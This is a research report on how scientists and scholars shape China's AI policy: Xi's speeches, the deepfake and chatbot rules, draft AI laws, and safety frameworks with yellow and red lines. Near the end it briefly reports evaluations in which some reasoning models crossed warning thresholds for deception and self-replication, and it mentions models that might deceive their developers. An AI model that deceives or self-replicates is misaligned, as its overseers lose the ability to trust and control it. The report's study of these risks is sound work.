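The best-known comment on an expert proposal came from Deng Xiaoping. In March 1986, four senior scientists warned him in a letter that China risked falling behind because the United States and Europe had begun large technology programmes. Two days later, Deng wrote on the letter that the matter needed a quick decision. The government then set up the 863 Program, which funded advanced research for three decades. Zheng later served as one of its chief scientists. The case shows how much a leader's comment can do, although the scientists'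 letter was not a routine internal report. There is also little doubt that the scientists influenced policy, because their proposal, Deng's instruction and the result are all on record.

Nothing comparable seems to have become public about the risk of losing control of AI. Universities often announce that a leader has commented on a report, since this helps researchers win promotion and funding. But they rarely publish the comment, and they have no reason to mention reports that nobody answered. Outsiders therefore know less about this channel than about any other, though institutes like Xue's may well rely on it most.

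Experts with foreign contacts can offer news of what other governments and laboratories are planning, which suits these reports. An editor can pass on a warning about a foreign development more safely than a criticism of Chinese policy, so a scientist who worries about loss of control might do best to write about an accident at an American company.

### Committees and counsellors

Official advisers can offer advice without being asked. The premier appoints counsellors to the State Council, who can send proposals to its leaders without going through a ministry. Members of the national academies of science and engineering can submit proposals through their academy. The AI governance committee that Xue chairs ranks lower, and the science ministry decides what to send on. The government usually publishes the names of such advisers but not their advice.

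Even so, outsiders can sometimes trace a policy back to an adviser's idea. In 2015 the Chinese Academy of Engineering began a study, led by the computer scientist Pan Yunhe, of what it called "AI 2.0". One of its themes was "hybrid-augmented intelligence", the combination of human and machine judgement. Zheng was the first author of a paper on it in early 2017, and the State Council's AI plan, published that July, adopted the term. The plan's use of the term is much better evidence of Zheng's influence than his lecture eight years later, because the term was unusual and he was part of the project that brought it to the government.

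In 2021, Xue's committee issued ethical norms for AI under which people should be able to stop an AI system at any time and AI should always remain under human control. It also recommended that organisations monitor risks and set up early-warning systems.

### Xi's letter to Andrew Yao

Very few scientists can expect a personal reply from Xi. In June 2024 he answered a letter from Andrew Yao, who had returned from the United States to teach in China twenty years earlier. In the reply, which state media published, Xi praised Yao's teaching and research and encouraged him to keep training talented people, but did not discuss the dangers of AI.

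The reply shows that Yao could get a letter to Xi, which is stronger evidence of access to the top than there is for any of the other six experts. It is not known whether Yao has used that access to talk about AI safety. ChinaTalk's writer counts Xi's reply among the signs that he favours scientists who worry about AI, as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton do. But Yao also has a Turing Award and gave up a career at Princeton to return to China, so Xi had enough reason to honour him whatever his views on AI.

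The letter's effect on other people may be more important. In Beijing three months earlier, Yao had signed the IDAIS statement on red lines. Xi's praise showed other Chinese scientists that signing it had not damaged Yao's standing. The praise also made Yao harder for a ministry to ignore.

### Comparing the words

Most of the advice is secret, so analysts look for experts' phrases in the leaders' speeches. A match is weak evidence of an expert's influence if the phrase was already common in official documents.

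| Leaders' wording | Expert text | Match | Difference | Already official language? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third Plenum, July 2024: oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI | Article by Yao, Xue, Bengio and others, May 2024, calling for government institutions able to oversee frontier AI | Government oversight | The Party named no institution and no particular danger | Yes. The State Council's 2017 plan had a section on supervising and evaluating AI safety |
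| Xi, April 2025: technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response | CnAISDA document, February 2025: "early warning thresholds" for catastrophic or existential risks | Early warning | Xi mentioned neither thresholds nor catastrophe | Mostly. The three-part phrase was new for AI, but its parts were not |
| Xi, April 2025: AI as an "international public good" | Report led by Xue and IDAIS Venice statement, 2024: AI safety as a "global public good" | "Public good" | Xi meant the benefits of AI, the experts meant protection from its risks | Yes. Leaders had long used it for the Belt and Road programme |
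| Xi, January 2026: technology out of control (*jishu shikong*) | TC260's framework, September 2025: preventing loss of control as a principle | *Shikong* | Xi was discussing several technologies, not just AI | In technical documents, since 2024 |
| Xi, July 2026: measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI | IDAIS Shanghai statement, July 2025, on keeping advanced AI under human control | The danger that people lose control | Xi did not say how it might happen or propose red lines | New for Xi on AI, but not for officials |
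| Xi, July 2026: AI "always under human control" | Ethical norms from Xue's committee, 2021 | The whole phrase | Xi left out the right to stop a system at any time | Yes, since at least the government's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 |

The Third Plenum decision also used stock phrases that had appeared before. The Party's official study materials on the decision, which Xi co-edited, stressed forward-looking prevention and keeping risks as low as possible, according to *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The State Council had used almost the same words in 2017.

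ChinaTalk's writer thought Xi's call for early warning was closer to CnAISDA's document than to earlier policy. Scott Singer went further in DigiChina's forum, taking Xi's remarks as a sign that CnAISDA was "gaining meaningful influence". Wagner and Zhou, whose organisation promotes AI safety in China, were more cautious because the 2021 ethical norms and a revised national emergency plan of February 2025 contained similar mechanisms.

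Their explanation is more convincing. The State Council's 2017 plan had already called for a mechanism to monitor AI security and give early warning. China's disaster planning follows the same order, and the 2007 Emergency Response Law has a chapter on monitoring and early warning, then one on emergency response. On 28 February 2025, eight weeks before Zheng's lecture, the Politburo held a study session on public security that grouped AI with natural disasters and food safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Officials who had just grouped AI with such risks would naturally want a warning system for it. CnAISDA's most distinctive word, "thresholds", had appeared only in its English document.

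If one person encouraged Chinese officials to treat AI as a possible emergency, it may still have been Xue. He chaired the committee that wrote the 2021 norms, and he had lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019. But his influence would have come from his expertise on China's own disasters and had little to do with his foreign contacts on AI.

Singer also said that Xi had borrowed "global public good" directly from statements such as the one IDAIS issued in Venice. This is doubtful because Xi's Chinese phrase means "international public good", which Xinhua mistranslated in its English report. ChinaTalk's writer thinks Xue's work may have influenced Xi's choice of words, but notes that Xi meant something different. The scientists argued that everyone gains when somebody makes AI safer, while Xi was talking about spreading AI to poorer countries.

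Xi's later use of the phrase supports that reading. The government repeated it in the opening lines of Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In his July 2026 speech, Xi called China a provider of international public goods in AI, then offered developing countries 5,000 training places and an AI system for weather warnings. Even the word "global" would not have been new, because Xi had promised in 2020 to make Chinese Covid vaccines a global public good.

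The January 2026 session shows how much a readout can leave out. In Xinhua's summary, Xi said only that officials should guard against "related risks". In the full Chinese text, published four months later, he repeated the formula about monitoring, warning and emergency response, and named technology out of control, ethical lapses and misuse of data as new risks. Because readouts can omit such details, Toner's observation about what Xi didn't mention in April 2025 is less certain. However, editors may have added the passage on risks before they published the January speech.

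Yu's lecture might explain why Xi mentioned technology getting out of control, because CAICT belongs to CnAISDA and collects safety pledges from AI companies. But Chinese diplomats had expressed the same worry years before. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records that in July 2023 China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He also asked for mechanisms to warn of risks and respond to them, and for a way to stop AI at critical moments. Zeng briefed the same meeting and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Zhang presumably had a prepared text, so Zeng's briefing is unlikely to have changed it, though the foreign ministry might have consulted Zeng beforehand.

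Kelly and Beall describe in *Ahead of Beijing* how they argued in Shanghai and Beijing for cooperation on loss of control before Trump's visit in May 2026. This American effort came too late to explain the January speech, in which Xi had already spoken of technology out of control, unless the editors added those words.

The phrase "always under human control" is the best candidate for evidence of expert influence. A committee that included Xue and Zeng used it in 2021, the government adopted it in 2023, and Xi used it in 2026. But the phrase isn't unusual in discussions of AI, and a party so concerned with control could easily have arrived at it without scientists. If Xi had repeated the more specific idea in the norms, that people should be able to stop a system at any time, that would have been much stronger evidence.

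### What did Xi mean by "loss of control"?

Xi's speech at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 was his fullest public statement on AI. He devoted the second of his four main points to safety, calling for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and asking countries to take AI's "inherent and secondary" risks seriously. In the same passage he objected to countries that put their own security above that of others, which sounds like a complaint about American export controls. He mentioned loss of control only once, near the end, saying that measures against it needed constant improvement.

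The specialists who commented in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech interpreted this differently. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote that it was Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. She thought "inherent" risks might mean flaws in the design of models, but she wasn't sure Xi shared the concerns of foreign safety researchers. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before had used a broader idea of human control, which included protecting people's judgement and power.

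Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a "subtle but meaningful" change. She wrote that leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks, but Xi had now given it a prominent place. He had also said more than usual about it at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu linked the change to the progress of Chinese models but did not claim to know whether Xi was sincere or whether action would follow.

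Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China was more interested in what officials would do than in what Xi believed. She expected more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish, even though Xi had repeated his support for open-source AI. Johanna Costigan, a DigiChina editor, paid more attention to Xi's appeal to developing countries and thought Beijing was openly looking for friends outside the West.

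The speech's text gives some support to both Arcesati and Lu. The terms "inherent" and "secondary" are close to the categories in TC260's 2025 framework, where inherent risks include defects in the models themselves. Someone who knew the technical work probably contributed to the speech. But Xi did not mention deception or resistance to shutdown, so an official could read "loss of control" as a warning about rogue models, criminals who misuse them, or companies that ignore the Party.

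Experts then explained the speech to the public. The next evening, Wei Kai, who runs CAICT's AI institute, told state television that Xi had shown how much importance China attached to developing and governing AI, according to Fudan University (2026). By 10 September, China's AI regulator had itself flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. That fits Schaefer's forecast of closer attention from regulators, though the warning does not require companies to test their models.

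## How do experts take part in writing China's AI laws and regulations?

The officials who write China's AI regulations consult many scholars and think tanks and ask some of them to draft parts of the text. Experts have contributed technical terms, general principles and a set of protections for delivery riders. But none of the binding rules they are known to have shaped is mainly about the risk of losing control of advanced AI. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although four groups of legal scholars have proposed one.

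### Where experts enter the policy funnel

Sheehan compares the making of Chinese AI rules to a funnel with four layers:

1. Real-world roots. A new technology, business model or scandal creates a problem, and economic and political conditions limit what regulators can do about it.
2. Xi Jinping and Party ideology. These determine what officials count as a problem and how they understand it. Advisers rarely propose anything that contradicts Xi's stated wishes.
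3. The world of ideas. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists argue about solutions. The debate on AI is unusually open because the subject is technical and new.
4. The Party and state bureaucracies. Ministries and Party bodies turn some of the proposals into regulations.

Most of the work on AI rules has happened in the last two layers, and experts take part in both. Any scholar can publish a proposal, but an official has to invite them to help with a draft. At the CAC, the choice of experts depends partly on which of its dozen or more bureaus is in charge, since each bureau head may have different contacts and may prefer lawyers to engineers. The CAC's legal bureau appears to have drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, while its cybersecurity coordination bureau drafted the first version of the chatbot rules, so a scholar who had helped with the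 deepfake rules couldn't count on being invited to work on the chatbot rules.

### How "deepfakes" became "deep synthesis"

China's deepfake rules took effect in January 2023. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traces them to February 2019, when an internet user replaced an actress's face with another star's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The video spread quickly and started arguments about copyright, privacy and actors' incomes. Its creator apologised and removed it within two days.

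Convincing fake videos raised concerns about Party ideology as well as actors' rights. The Party has long tried to control which stories reach the public, and in 2016 Xi had told the official media that they must serve the Party. The CAC was therefore bound to take an interest in a tool for making such videos.

Almost all early Chinese state media articles on deepfakes cited American research. One article described a US defence agency's project to detect fake videos, and another cited an explainer from the Carnegie Endowment. All of this was public, so nobody needed a position abroad to learn about it.

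The CAC also asked an industry alliance, which CAICT leads in practice, to study the technology. The alliance set up a committee under CAICT, Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It held workshops with academics and companies, collected examples of software that made or detected deepfakes, and began working out how to test the detectors. This let the CAC learn about the subject before committing to a rule.

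The technology company Tencent, which owns film and games businesses, had reason to fear strict rules on AI-generated media. In May 2020 its research institute argued in a report that the word "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised the whole technology. The institute proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in the state media. That December the Party's Central Committee put deepfakes on a list of subjects that needed regulation. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) used the term "deep synthesis" in the draft rules it published in January 2022.

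The CAC normally sends a draft to its other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and then back to the ministries. It may consult more than a hundred experts on one regulation. Most comment on the text, but some write parts of it, occasionally as members of a formal drafting group. The final rules on synthetic content, which MIIT and the police ministry also signed, require companies to watermark that content, visibly label anything that might mislead people, and review what users ask for and receive. The agencies signed them on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

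The new name is good evidence of Tencent's influence, because the term was so rare before the company's report, but Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft. Tencent may also have regretted part of the result, because the CAC's definition covered the many harmless uses, including AI-written text, that its report had described to improve the technology's image.

### Protections for delivery riders

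Scholars had a clearer effect on the rules for recommendation algorithms, which the CAC and three other agencies signed in December 2021. These rules were meant to stop news apps from promoting whatever users liked to read over what the Party wanted them to read. Yet one article of the rules requires companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, a subject well outside the CAC's usual work.

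Sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years surveying food delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their work for a long report on riders who ran red lights, and sometimes died, trying to meet delivery times set by an algorithm. The report caused a national outcry. People who advised on the regulation told Sheehan that the report and the outcry were the reason for the new protections.

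This is stronger evidence than a shared phrase because it comes from people who took part. Conduct also changed somewhat. An engineering manager at one delivery company told Sheehan that changing its algorithm had become a top priority, although riders' conditions apparently remained harsh.

The sociologists had read American scholars, but they succeeded because of a magazine and its angry readers. Scientists who fear losing control of AI would find it hard to do the same, because the disasters they describe haven't happened. The nearest to one so far is probably OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly in China early in 2026. Several agencies warned about it within weeks, according to Concordia AI, but mostly about security problems such as leaked data and malicious plug-ins.

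### The ethical norms of 2021

Xue Lan's committee had more direct access to policymaking because the science ministry had created it. Its Ethical Norms for New Generation AI, published in September 2021, require human control over AI but contain no penalties. Under the norms, people should be free to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with one, or stop a system, and humans are ultimately responsible for what AI does.

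Some of this resembles foreign documents. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission listed human agency and oversight first among its requirements for trustworthy AI. By 2021 the idea was common enough that the Chinese committee could have taken it from many places. The committee contributed a Chinese text, backed by a ministry, that others could cite.

The science ministry was working on binding ethics rules at the same time. It released a draft in July 2021, two months before Xue's committee released its norms, so the draft can't have been based on them, though the committee may have advised on both. In March 2022, the Central Committee and the State Council issued a policy based on the ministry's draft. The policy named AI as one of three fields of particular concern, along with the life sciences and medicine.

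That work eventually led to AI-specific obligations. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other bodies issued measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to have an ethics committee review their AI projects before they begin, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. The draft had called for institutions to set up committees only where conditions allowed, but the final version dropped that exception.

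A committee could use such a review to check whether people can stop a system, as the 2021 norms recommend. Whether it does will depend on its members and on the detailed standards, which CAICT and another institute are developing.

### Agile governance and graded regulation

Xue's best claim to have influenced official language is the term "agile governance" (*minjie zhili*). Under this approach, regulators issue limited rules early and revise them as they see the effects, instead of waiting until they understand a technology well enough to write a complete law. The World Economic Forum promoted the idea in a 2018 white paper. In June 2019, Xue's committee made it one of eight principles for governing AI. Two months later, Xue and a colleague, Zhao Jing, published an article applying it to the regulation of new industries.

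The term soon reached higher levels of policy, appearing in the Central Committee's 2022 policy on ethics and in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi announced in 2023. Xue chaired the body that first officially applied the term to AI and wrote about it at length when it was still fairly new in China. Chinese AI policy has no better-documented case of an imported phrase, although that body used the phrase before Xue's article explained it.

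It is less clear that the phrase "agile governance" changed what regulators did. The CAC already tended to issue a rule quickly and replace it when it proved inadequate. It issued its first rules on deepfakes in November 2019, two months after public criticism of a face-swapping app, and the rules were vague about which uses they covered. Agile governance may just have been a respectable name for this habit. It is also an argument against a comprehensive AI law, because a law is harder to revise than a regulation.

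Graded regulation (*fenlei fenji*) sorts AI systems by type and level of risk and imposes stricter duties where the risk is higher. The EU's AI Act, which Chinese scholars followed closely, does the same. But Chinese regulators had sorted computer systems into security grades since the 2000s, and a 2021 law applied a similar method to data. A CAC official who wanted to grade AI systems could therefore have drawn on these Chinese precedents instead of the EU's act or Xue's articles.

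### Who softened the chatbot rules?

The CAC published draft rules on generative AI on its own in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other bodies in July, and that version was much easier for companies to follow.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | No exemption for work that never reaches the public | Exempt if the organisation offers no service to the public in China |
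| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Banned content | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the model and report to the authorities, with no fixed deadline |
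| Security assessment | Before any public launch | Only for services able to influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Approach | No mention of graded regulation | "Inclusive and prudent", with graded regulation |

Scholars, companies and officials argued over the draft that spring in workshops, articles and private lobbying, according to Sheehan. No public record connects a particular scholar to a particular change. Some changes hardly needed an expert, because every affected company would have pointed out that a chatbot trained on millions of websites can't learn only from true statements.

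The other agencies that signed the rules may have mattered as much as the scholars. When the market regulator signed on to the rules on recommendation algorithms, a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition appeared in the final text, and Sheehan thinks the regulator probably asked for it. By the same reasoning, the science ministry and the NDRC, which both signed the generative AI rules, probably led to those rules' more generous treatment of research and industry.

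The research exemption lets a company train a powerful model and use it internally without following these rules. People worried about loss of control had reason to be disappointed, because a model that deceives its developers could do damage before release. If scholars helped to obtain the exemption, they probably did so to protect research, and nobody in the debate seems to have pressed concerns about extreme risks strongly.

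The CAC followed a similar course with AI companions in 2026. AI Safety in China compares the December draft with the final rules issued in April. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in an emergency such as a suicide threat. The final rules require the company only to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. But the protections for children became stricter, and companies may no longer offer minors virtual partners.

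### Scholars write their own AI laws

In June 2023 the State Council announced it would prepare a draft AI law for the legislature. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body, published a model law within months, and DigiChina held a forum on it that August. A second group, with Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL) in a leading role, published its own draft law in March 2024.

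Both drafts covered AI in general but singled out risky systems differently. The CASS scholars proposed a negative list of activities for which a developer would need a permit. Zhang's group proposed extra duties for "critical AI", a category that included systems used in essential infrastructure and general models above a certain size. The permit would let officials stop a project before it started. Extra duties are less burdensome for companies but depend more on later supervision.

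Concordia AI recorded that both groups addressed extreme risks more explicitly in early 2026. The CASS scholars outlined ten changes for a fourth version of their model law. These would require developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, to monitor and assess risks throughout a model's life. Developers would also have to take technical measures against catastrophes from loss of control or cascading failures. The same requirements would apply to AI agents.

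The CUPL group wrote in similar terms about risks that grow from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme", and also named misuse as a risk. It called for safety standards for frontier models, warning mechanisms, emergency procedures and rules on accountability for extreme harm. The CASS proposal is closer to a set of duties for developers, while CUPL's is a research agenda, but the groups now share some members and may be moving toward a common position.

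None of this can be confidently traced to Zhang's work at the UN. Her group published its draft five months after she joined the UN advisory body, so her work there could have influenced it, but she was prominent in the Chinese debate before her appointment. The body's main recommendations were for international institutions, such as a fund to help poorer countries, which have no obvious place in a domestic law. Her knowledge of Chinese regulation may well have helped her get the UN seat, rather than the seat shaping her work on Chinese regulation.

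Two newer drafts focus less on catastrophe. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law", less than half as long as the earlier drafts. It would ban some uses, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance, and list others as high-risk, but leave most details to later regulations. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had previously argued for a separate law on risk.

Four institutes at Zhejiang University followed in October with a draft, which Caixin described in *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). Caixin introduced it with questions about illustrators whose work companies use to train AI, liability for a chatbot's mistakes, and victims of face-swapped videos. The scholars it interviewed said the draft also responded to companies' complaints about duplicate compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on small firms.

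### Proposals from delegates

Scholars can also try to persuade a delegate to take up their ideas. Thirty deputies to the National People's Congress can together submit a motion for a new law, and any deputy can send the authorities a suggestion. Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body of business people, academics and other public figures, can make proposals but cannot vote on laws. In March 2025 Lei Jun, founder of the electronics company Xiaomi, used his position as a deputy to call for stronger legislation against AI face-swapping and voice imitation.

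Unlike people who write articles, deputies can expect a reply to their proposals. According to HK01's *兩會2026｜趙樂際：將制定金融法、醫療保障法 加強AI立法研究* (2026), the legislature dealt with 269 motions from its 2025 session. They covered 27 legislative projects that had since passed or gone forward for review, and 50 more that were on official plans. Deputies also made 9,160 suggestions during that session. These figures cover every subject, and many of the projects were probably under way before the deputies proposed them.

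Delegates don't always want a new law. In People's Daily Online's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* (2026), Zhang Yi, a member of the advisory conference, praised the existing combination of rules because it leaves room for trial and error. Fu Ying, once the legislature's spokeswoman, probably knows better than most of her academic colleagues that a well-received proposal may not become law.

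### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature has passed one general provision on AI, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law. Its Standing Committee added the article on 28 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under it, the state supports AI research and innovation, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. Concordia AI found no new legal requirements in the article. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, its value is that it gives later regulations a basis in statute.

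Zhang Linghan had described this approach in two newspaper essays, one in the Party's *People's Daily*. According to AI Safety in China, she argued that AI legislation was evolving, not stalling, and that the country needed changes to many laws, not just a single new one. One of her examples was the Road Traffic Safety Law. A revision of that law is in the government's plan for 2026, but the police ministry published a draft with provisions on self-driving cars in 2021, so Zhang may have been explaining a choice that officials had already made.

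Her essays are interesting because she had led work on a comprehensive draft. An adviser who wants to stay useful can't insist on a law that the leadership has postponed, and adding AI provisions to existing laws at least allows some progress.

### Is a comprehensive law coming?

The official plans of 2023 and 2024 included a draft AI law, but later plans shifted towards promoting AI's "healthy development" within the existing legal system, according to the legal guide Chambers. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan then called for faster work on "comprehensive legislation" to promote that development, which could mean a single law or a coordinated set of changes.

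The legislature, which would have to pass any such law, has been more cautious. In its March 2026 work report, it promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. Its plan for the year has 15 bills carried over and 19 new ones, and the Hong Kong news service ET Net mentioned no AI law in its account of them. Legal 500 says that AI legislation is in the legislature's plans for both 2025 and 2026, but that no official draft has appeared.

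Xi called for new laws in his Shanghai speech in July 2026, which Trivium China (2026) considered a notable rise in his attention to regulation. Xi's call makes a law easier to propose, but it doesn't specify what the law should contain, and the reasons for delay remain.

The most important reason China has no unified AI law is probably the fear of holding back an industry that the leadership wants to lead the world. Two articles in the state media in April 2026 argued that conditions were "not ripe" for such a law and that it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Ministries also have little need for one, since they can already issue binding rules in their own fields. A unified law would reopen the question of who is in charge, particularly if it followed the first CASS model law and created a national AI office.

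Legal scholars also disagree with each other. Zhi Zhenfeng works at the same CASS law institute as Zhou Hui, a leading contributor to the model law. But *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), China Daily's joint interview with Zhi and Dai Xin of Peking University, recommends starting with sector-specific rules and passing a national law once conditions allow. It lists data, computing power, algorithm registration and liability as the priorities for the next three to five years. It mentions "safety red lines" but not loss of control. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in late 2025 because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

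The scholars' drafts have therefore influenced debate much more than legislation, but the courts may have started to use them. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on handling AI disputes. It allows judges to reduce the liability of people who give away code modules for free and publicly explain the modules' functions and risks. The CASS model law had proposed an exemption on almost the same conditions. The court may have had other sources, since European law also treats free software leniently, but the conditions are specific enough that the model law is a likely source.

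The court also told judges to consider how general and specialised models, and open and closed ones, differ in the risks they spread and in how far people can control them. That could eventually matter to a company whose model escapes its control. But judges can act only after a dispute arises, whereas the CASS and CUPL scholars want developers to look for the danger beforehand.

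## How have foreign safety methods entered Chinese standards and company commitments?

Chinese companies and standards bodies have adopted much of the testing that foreign developers use to look for dangerous abilities in AI models, but they have mostly left out the accompanying promise to hold back a model that proves too dangerous. The testing and the promise are both part of a method called the safety framework, which reached China through company pledges and a state-backed laboratory.

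In a safety framework, a developer decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and what it will do if a model acquires them. It sets a threshold, a test result that would show the danger is close, and tests each new model against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer takes the steps it chose beforehand, such as restricting who can use the model or delaying its release. The developer decides early because a company with an expensive new model and impatient investors is badly placed to judge whether the model is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic, an American developer, published the first such framework in September 2023.

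### The pledges in Seoul and Beijing

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, was the only Chinese company among them. Two other Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed later.

In December 2024 China's AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT runs, released its own safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. AI Frontiers describes them as closely mirroring the Seoul commitments, and Scott Singer saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States, as quoted in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). The resemblance is strongest in the main pledges on testing and fixing problems, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*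 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) quotes, and much weaker in the rest.

| Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assess risks before release and throughout a model's life | Assess safety before release and keep testing throughout a model's life, including red teaming and alignment checks | Kept, with more detail about the tests |
| Give named people responsibility for safety, and enough resources | Set up safety teams | Kept |
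| Report publicly on how the company is carrying out its promises, and tell governments more | Disclose safety measures | Softened |
| Explain in advance how the company will keep risks below its thresholds | Create ways to manage vulnerabilities and other risks, and fix problems promptly | Softened, because a company can wait for the problem to appear |
| Set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable | No thresholds | Dropped |
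| Do not develop or release a model if safeguards can't keep the risk below the threshold | No such promise | Dropped |
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | No such promise | Dropped |

In red teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. Alignment checks look at whether it pursues the aims its developers intended.

The Chinese companies gave up little by promising to test, since the CAC's 2023 rules already required many of them to pass a security assessment before launching a chatbot. A threshold would have been a bigger concession, because it might one day stop a company from releasing a profitable model. The Alliance may also have wanted a text that all seventeen companies could sign, including those whose models were far from dangerous.

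Another possible reason is that Chinese experts tend to want governments to have the power to stop a model. Zhou Hui, the legal scholar behind one of the draft AI laws, wants the State Council to be able to suspend the development or release of an extremely dangerous system, according to AI Safety in China. A 2025 report for the World Internet Conference proposed international emergency procedures for halting models once somebody identifies a catastrophic risk. Zeng Yi led the report with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, and about 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. The CAC organises the conference, so the proposal could reach the regulator, but officials hardly mentioned AI at the main sessions.

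The Alliance's companies revised their commitments in July 2025, at the World AI Conference session that CnAISDA organised. They promised to assess more carefully how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent abuse in high-risk situations. Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. Five companies signed for the first time, but DeepSeek did not sign the new version.

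### Yellow lines and red lines

The thresholds missing from the company pledges appeared the same month in the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Lab wrote with Concordia AI. The two organizations offered the framework as a model for other developers to adopt.

The framework has two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model approaches one should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. A red line marks an unacceptable risk, and crossing one can lead the developer to restrict further work on the model or its public release. The framework sets detailed thresholds for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. For instance, a model crosses a red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread.

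Before building a model, a developer following the framework predicts what it will be able to do, using scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used in training. The developer then tests the finished model before release and monitors it afterwards. The suggested biology tests include WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. American research groups led the work on both. A model that does well on such tests may still be little help in a real laboratory, so deciding whether a score means the model has crossed a red line requires judgement.

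Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI also published tests of Chinese and foreign models against the framework. None of the models crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. Some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication.

Inspect, the British software that the lab used, gives a model tasks, lets it use tools and scores the results. Shared software makes it easier for researchers in two countries to repeat each other's tests. According to AI Frontiers, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noticed that the lab had moved closer to British and American practice in the risks it studied and in its methods. Chinese researchers had previously done little work on strategic deception or on the spread of biological and chemical weapons.

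This is the clearest case of a foreign safety method entering China nearly intact. The lab adopted the thresholds, some of the tests and the software together, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But all of these were public, so the lab's choice of partner is better evidence of a personal connection.

### Concordia AI's place in the middle

Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works with both foreign and Chinese institutions, often through the same people. Its head of international AI governance, Kwan Yee Ng, is listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Its founder, Brian Tse, spoke about managing frontier risks at an international standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. He and a colleague, Duan Yawen, also contributed to a Peking University-led paper on AI deception. Concordia AI wrote a section on biosecurity for a volume organised by the Chinese Academy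 of Sciences.

The group knows which foreign safety methods are in use, and can therefore help a Chinese institution write its own document based on them as well as translate foreign ones. In an interview on Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Tse discussed shared red lines, risk management frameworks and plans for AI emergencies as possible areas of cooperation between China and the United States. Chinese scientists can bring the Shanghai framework to such talks as well as foreign texts.

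By the spring of 2026, Concordia AI had also joined the TC260 working group on AI safety, according to AI Safety in China. Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab chairs the group, so both organisations behind the framework can now argue for thresholds to the people who draft national standards.

They have not clearly succeeded yet. At the working group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". A few days later, in April 2026, TC260 published priorities that included agent safety, companion chatbots and data protection, according to Concordia AI, but no capability thresholds for frontier models.

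Concordia AI's own accounts are harder to assess because it has several roles. It helped write the framework, tests Chinese models for dangerous abilities, and publishes the newsletter from which many foreigners learn about the results. It has an interest in making Chinese AI safety look worth supporting, and it needs the trust of the companies and officials it describes. Even so, it regularly publishes unflattering findings about Chinese developers.

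### Who gets to write a standard

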